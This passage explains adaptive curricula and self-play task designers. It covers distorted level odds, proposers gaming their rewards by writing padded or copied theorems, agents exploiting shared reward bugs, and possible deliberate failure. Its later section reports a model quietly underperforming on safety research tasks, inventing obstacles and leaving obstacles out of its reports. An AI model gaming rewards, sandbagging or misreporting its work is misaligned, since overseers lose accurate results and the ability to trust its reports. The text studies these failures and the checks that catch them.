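Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain unavoidable regret, and they say such regret has rarely been a serious problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual regret estimates are too inaccurate to single out levels with unavoidable regret, so better estimates could make the problem more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories are possible on which levels, which is easy to compute for a small maze but probably not for a software task.

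### When the curriculum changes the odds

A designer can teach an agent the wrong policy using only realistic levels, if it shows them in the wrong proportions. Suppose a closed door hides a reward of 1 in 80% of real levels and nothing in the rest, and the agent can take a safe reward of 0.6 instead. Opening the door is better, with an average reward of 0.8. But if only half the doors in the training curriculum hide a reward, opening them yields an average of 0.5, so the agent learns to take the safe reward. In real use, it then gets 0.2 less per attempt on average than it would by opening the door, even though it learned the best policy for its training levels.

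Maximizing regret can lead a designer to distort the odds like this. While the agent opens doors, its regret is 0.6 at an empty door and 0 at a paying one, so the designer shows empty doors. Once the agent refuses to open doors, its regret is 0.4 at a paying door and 0 at an empty one, so the designer switches to paying doors. At equilibrium, 60% of doors pay and the agent opens 40% of them. That policy earns 0.68 at the real odds, while always opening would earn 0.8.

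*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift. It matters only for facts the agent cannot work out in time. For example, if light shows under 90% of paying doors and 30% of empty ones, the agent should open a lit door and refuse a dark one under both the real and the distorted odds, so the curriculum does no harm.

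The simplest correction is to draw the hidden fact at its real odds instead of letting the designer set it. Jiang and colleagues tested this in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple was correct in 70% of levels, for a reward of 3, and the banana in the other 30%, for a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana was therefore best, averaging 3.0 against 2.1 for the apple. Robust replay kept switching which fruit was correct and did worst. Domain randomization used the real odds, but its return levelled off at about 1 because the agent rarely learned to get through the rooms. When the fruit was drawn at the real odds and the designer still chose the rooms, the agent learned both to navigate and to pick the banana.

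This correction is too restrictive when the hidden fact affects the whole attempt. Black ice is rare and a driver cannot see it, but a driving agent needs practice on it, so the designer should be free to choose icy roads. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, lets it do so and corrects what the agent learns from them:

1. The designer picks a level, such as an icy track, and the agent starts driving.
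2. At each step, the algorithm works out how likely each hidden fact is, given the real odds and everything the agent has seen so far.
3. It draws a fictitious state from those probabilities and simulates the agent's chosen action there.
4. The agent learns from the simulated reward and next state.

The agent is then maximizing

$$\bar U_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\bar U(\pi \mid \tau)\big]$$

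where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of histories that the curriculum produces, and $\bar U(\pi \mid \tau)$ is the return the agent should expect after history $\tau$ at the real odds. In the door example, the designer could still show empty doors half the time, but each time the agent opened one, the algorithm would redraw the contents and pay 1 with probability 0.8.

The table gives average returns on unseen racing tracks. At the real odds, about 6% of a track is icy on average.

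| Ice on the track | Domain randomization | Robust replay | Replay, ice drawn at real odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real odds | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR lost no performance in ordinary conditions and did much better on heavy ice. Robust replay had trained its agents on too little ice, probably because clear tracks allow higher returns and so more regret. One might expect a regret-based designer to do the opposite, using too much ice and producing a timid driver, so a team could not safely correct the distortion by guessing its direction.

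The method requires the true probabilities and a simulator that can jump to any state. In this test, a second simulator served as a perfect model of the road. The method also assumes that the designer never drops a kind of level entirely, but in the T-maze example the designer does.

### Useless tasks from rewarded designers

In self-play for language models, the designer (often called the proposer or conjecturer) usually gets a higher reward for tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. Several recent experiments have measured how designers respond to that incentive over long runs.

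*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. For each unsolved theorem, the designer wrote a related and supposedly easier one. If the agent proved a share $s$ of its attempts, the designer earned $1-s$, or nothing if the agent never succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. Late in training, over 80% of the designer's theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as the originals'. The designer's theorems gave the agent more solvable problems to train on, but this did not help it solve more of the original theorems.

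To prevent the decline, Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each new theorem for clarity and relevance to its target. The designer's reward is this score multiplied by the solve-rate reward. With the Guide, the theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the originals. The projected final share of solved theorems rose modestly, from 65.5% to 67.1%, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1%. Freezing the designer also prevented the decline, but it worked less well than training the designer with or without the Guide, because the agent soon learned all it could from a fixed designer.

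*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) addresses the same drift towards artificial complexity by having the designer adjust its theorems to increase a measure of diversity. This measure depends on how closely neighbouring theorems are connected.

A more informative reward can produce a different shortcut. In *CompassPlay* (2026), the designer earns more when training on its task would move the agent's weights in the same direction as training on a reference problem. In the Lean experiments, the reference was a theorem that the designer could see in its prompt, and the easiest way to match it was to copy it. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies, many with only the names changed. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor:

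$$r = \cos(g, g_{\text{ref}})\,(1 - J)$$

Here $g$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ are the two gradients, and $J$ is the share of words that the new theorem and the reference have in common. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 gets a reward of about 0.1, while a less similar theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.3 gets 0.35. The copy rate stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 on. Rewarding novelty alone also stopped the copying, but the agent then solved slightly fewer theorems than with the ordinary difficulty reward.

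Bad tasks did far more damage in *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026). The designer writes a short Python program and the agent predicts its output. A gate runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times. The researchers varied the gate, the designer's answer key and the agent's reward, which was given either for the correct output or for agreeing with its other answers to the same question. They also repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always have one definite output. The table shows the agent's accuracy after training. Before training, it was about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language.

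| Agent's reward | Designer's answer key | Python, gate on | Python, gate off | Small language, gate off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | True output | 71% | 0.2% | 50% |
| Correct output | Its own claim | not tested | 0.6% | 58% |
| Agreement | True output | 67% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Agreement | Its own claim | 67% | 0.7% | 18% |

Without the gate, the designer wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how decimals were displayed. No answer to these is reliably right, so even rewarding correct answers taught the agent nothing. The designer's reward was 1 minus the agent's success rate, which is highest for tasks nobody can solve. These invalid tasks destroyed training, while the designer's shortcuts in the Lean experiments mostly wasted it, since every theorem the agent proved there was at least true.

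Other systems build the gate into the designer's reward. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) discards malformed tasks and tasks whose completion a program can't check, and gives the designer no reward for them. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the designer writes optimization problems together with code that solves them. Its reward is the product of three factors, so an invalid problem receives zero, and a valid one with wrong code receives at most a small amount. The third factor depends on how informative the problem's structure is for the agent, and its target changes as the agent improves.

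### When the designer and agent share a faulty reward

A gate on tasks does not correct the reward. If the designer's score comes from the same faulty reward as the agent's, adaptation can make the fault's effect on training worse. Suppose an agent can get a return of at most 1 on any level by doing the task as intended, but can get 5 on a few levels by exploiting a bug. An agent that gets 1 on every level has a regret of 4 on the levels with the bug, so a designer that can estimate the best possible return will choose those levels. In PAIRED, this could happen as soon as the antagonist found the bug. The designer would then train the agent to exploit the bug, and the regret would disappear once the agent had learned to do so.

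That argument follows from the definition of regret, but Pu and colleagues measured something similar. When the agent was rewarded for agreement and no gate was in place, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum and its accuracy was close to zero. A designer with the true outputs did not correct this, because it earned more reward when the agent was wrong. Both were near their maximum reward, so neither had an incentive to change.

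The collapse in Python was faster with the true outputs than with the designer's own claims. Pu and colleagues think this is because a well-informed designer writes clean, well-structured programs, and the agent's answers converge more quickly on these. The effect may not be general, because in the small language the agent ended with higher accuracy under the better-informed designer (38% against 18%).

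A more reliable reward addresses the cause of the problem. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses formal verification, in which a program proves that Rust code meets its specification, so the agent cannot earn reward with code that merely passes a few tests. It can still earn reward for meeting a specification that leaves out what people wanted, and in self-play the designer writes the specifications.

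### Whether an agent could fail on purpose

A designer that responds to failure gives the agent some influence over its own curriculum. Suppose an agent can succeed now and earn 1, after which the designer makes the next $N$ attempts harder, with a success rate of $p_h$. If it fails, the next $N$ attempts are easier, with a success rate of $p_e$. Failing pays if

$$N\,(p_e - p_h) > 1$$

With success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, two later attempts are enough. Zhang, Chen and Parkes assumed that agents ignore such effects.

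Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes the same assumption true. Each attempt has its own return, so an agent gains nothing by failing now to get easier levels later. An incentive to fail deliberately could appear if the return covered several levels in a row, or if a language model understood how its training worked and cared about what came next. Sharing weights between the agent and the designer, as in models that design their own training, raises a related worry, because the same weights are then rewarded both for solving tasks and for writing tasks that the model fails.

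The available evidence suggests that agents do not routinely fail on purpose to get easier levels. Pu and colleagues used one model as both designer and agent and rewarded the designer for the agent's failures, yet accuracy rose from 14% to around 70% with the gate on. The collapse without the gate does not look deliberate, since ambiguous tasks and a reward for agreement are simpler explanations. There seems to be no documented case of an agent failing for this purpose, but few experiments would have detected one, because deliberate and ordinary failures look the same in the designer's records. A direct test would compare a model's success rate when it is told that its results will determine its future tasks with its success rate when it is told that they will not.

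### Designers that do poor work without saying so

A language-model designer could also fail its users without exploiting its score. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which is quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project to test models for sabotage made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the team switched to another model.

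To measure this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (IT之家). The tasks in each pair differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

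Most of the gap remained when the researchers excluded attempts in which Astra openly refused or wrote in its reasoning that it would withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when they excluded every attempt whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. In everyday use by OpenAI staff, Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rates may be higher, since Astra often underperformed without writing down such a decision.

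OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. Its staff favour a simpler explanation: the model treats some of these tasks as dubious and avoids refusing openly. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which is consistent with that explanation. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and IT之家 reports that one of the graders used in training scored quiet withholding above both open refusal and full completion on certain tests. OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the gap to grow.

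Others quoted by Mowshowitz took the result more seriously. Nate Soares of MIRI said such surprises are a reason to back off from having AI systems improve AI systems. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said an aligned model would simply tell the user it did not want to help.

These were coding tasks, so they are indirect evidence about designers. But some of a designer's most useful work resembles the work Astra did badly, such as finding ways to cheat a verifier or building situations that tempt an agent to misbehave. A hacker model that quietly skipped the worst exploits would make an environment look well repaired. The problem may persist in newer models. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also had the lowest cheating rate in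 Gray Swan's tests, so a low cheating rate does not guarantee candid reports.

A team can check for this by planting known flaws and counting how many the designer reports. The team can also give the same job to two different models, which is in effect how OpenAI's researchers discovered the problem.

### Limits, hidden tests and human review

The easiest safeguard is to restrict what the designer may change, for example by drawing the fruit at the real odds. But this can reduce performance. On tracks with 40% ice, agents whose designer could not choose the ice scored 75, compared with 195 under SAMPLR. People also have to anticipate which setting the designer might misuse, and the restriction may rule out the level that would correct a wrong goal.

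Tests that the designer cannot see guard against failures nobody anticipated. *CompassPlay* provides some evidence that such tests help. In its coding experiments, the reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems that never appeared in the designer's prompt, and the reward needed no novelty factor. The agent trained only on coding tasks, but it scored 2.7 points higher on mathematics than it did with a difficulty reward. However, the two experiments differed in other ways, and the gain shrinks to 0.7 points when both methods get the same 69 hours of processor time.

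A hidden test still leaks information to the designer if its scores feed into the designer's reward. The team therefore needs another test that influences nothing and is sensitive enough to detect problems in time. When Pu and colleagues let 5% of faulty programs through the gate, the gap between the agent's reward and its accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on tests of the same skill collapsed only when 40% got through, and even then an average over several kinds of test looked normal. Comparing reward with accuracy during training gave the earliest warning.

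Human review helped Bailey and colleagues, who wrote the Guide's instructions after reading theorems generated over a long trial run and noting what was wrong with them. A distorted curriculum is much harder to spot than an absurdly long theorem, because each level may be reasonable on its own, as the door levels were. A reviewer therefore also has to compare how often each kind of level appears with how often it occurs in real use. Reading a designer's output also doesn't show what it left out.

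### Whether the designer needs a designer

Each of these remedies adds a component that can also fail. A designer that corrects an agent's bad habits may have bad habits of its own, and would then presumably need a designer too. Bailey and colleagues kept the Guide frozen, but they expect that it would also have to learn for the hardest problems, because different stepping stones become helpful as training progresses. They suggest training it on which problems quickly led to a solved target. The Guide would then have its own score, and it could learn to exploit that score instead of proposing helpful problems.

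The regress can stop at a component that does not learn. The gate in Pu and colleagues' experiments only runs a program twice and compares the outputs, and it kept training stable under every reward they tried with it. Lean's proof checker is more complicated, but it also stays the same however clever the designer becomes. A checker can be much simpler than what it checks, so a chain of checkers does not have to become more capable at each step.

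The objection is stronger for questions that no simple program can settle. Running a program twice shows that a task has a definite answer, and Lean can check that a proof is correct, but neither shows that a task is worth learning from or that the agent is becoming what people wanted. People have to judge that at some point, through the tests they choose or the output they read. Another learned layer can only apply judgements people have already made to more tasks.

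### Safety arguments about open-ended systems

Some researchers think the difficulty goes deeper than any particular score. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. If $M_t$ is the observer's predictive model at time $t$, $A_{t'}$ is what the system produces at time $t'$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, novelty means

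$$\forall\, t < t' \;\; \exists\, t^* > t' : \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_t, A_{t'})\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_t, A_{t^*})\big]$$

Something still harder to predict will come later, however far ahead the observer looks. Sheth and colleagues conclude that nobody can know in advance whether everything such a system produces will be safe. They add that a safety test goes out of date as the system changes, and that individually well-aligned components can behave badly in combination. In their view, a system can have at most two of speed, novelty and safety. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that existing safety frameworks are unlikely to be enough and that researchers must address these problems before large-scale deployment.

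Rohin Shah replied to the earlier paper by Ecoffet and colleagues in *Alignment Newsletter #115*. He expects open-ended search to have the same kinds of safety problems as ordinary deep reinforcement learning, though of different difficulty, and to need much the same safety work. He was most interested in how an environment's properties shape the agents trained in it, such as which properties an environment needs to produce agents that avoid risk. Ecoffet and colleagues had left open whether such searches can be controlled. One of their proposals, as Shah summarizes it, is to copy a search partway through, continue the copies with different random seeds, and see how similar the results are.

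Unpredictable output also does not by itself imply unpredictable safety. The definition is about predicting the output itself, and an observer may be able to rule out a dangerous property without predicting anything else. For example, nobody can predict which maze ACCEL will produce after a million edits, but it will certainly be a maze. This argument works well for designers that fill in the settings of a fixed generator, but much less well for language models that write whole programs, because the space of possible programs has no comparable limit.

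Sheth and colleagues also say that any guidance for an open-ended system needs constant adaptation. The experiments with language models only partly support this. A fixed gate kept invalid tasks out while the designer and agent both changed, but Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed judge of usefulness to fall behind eventually.
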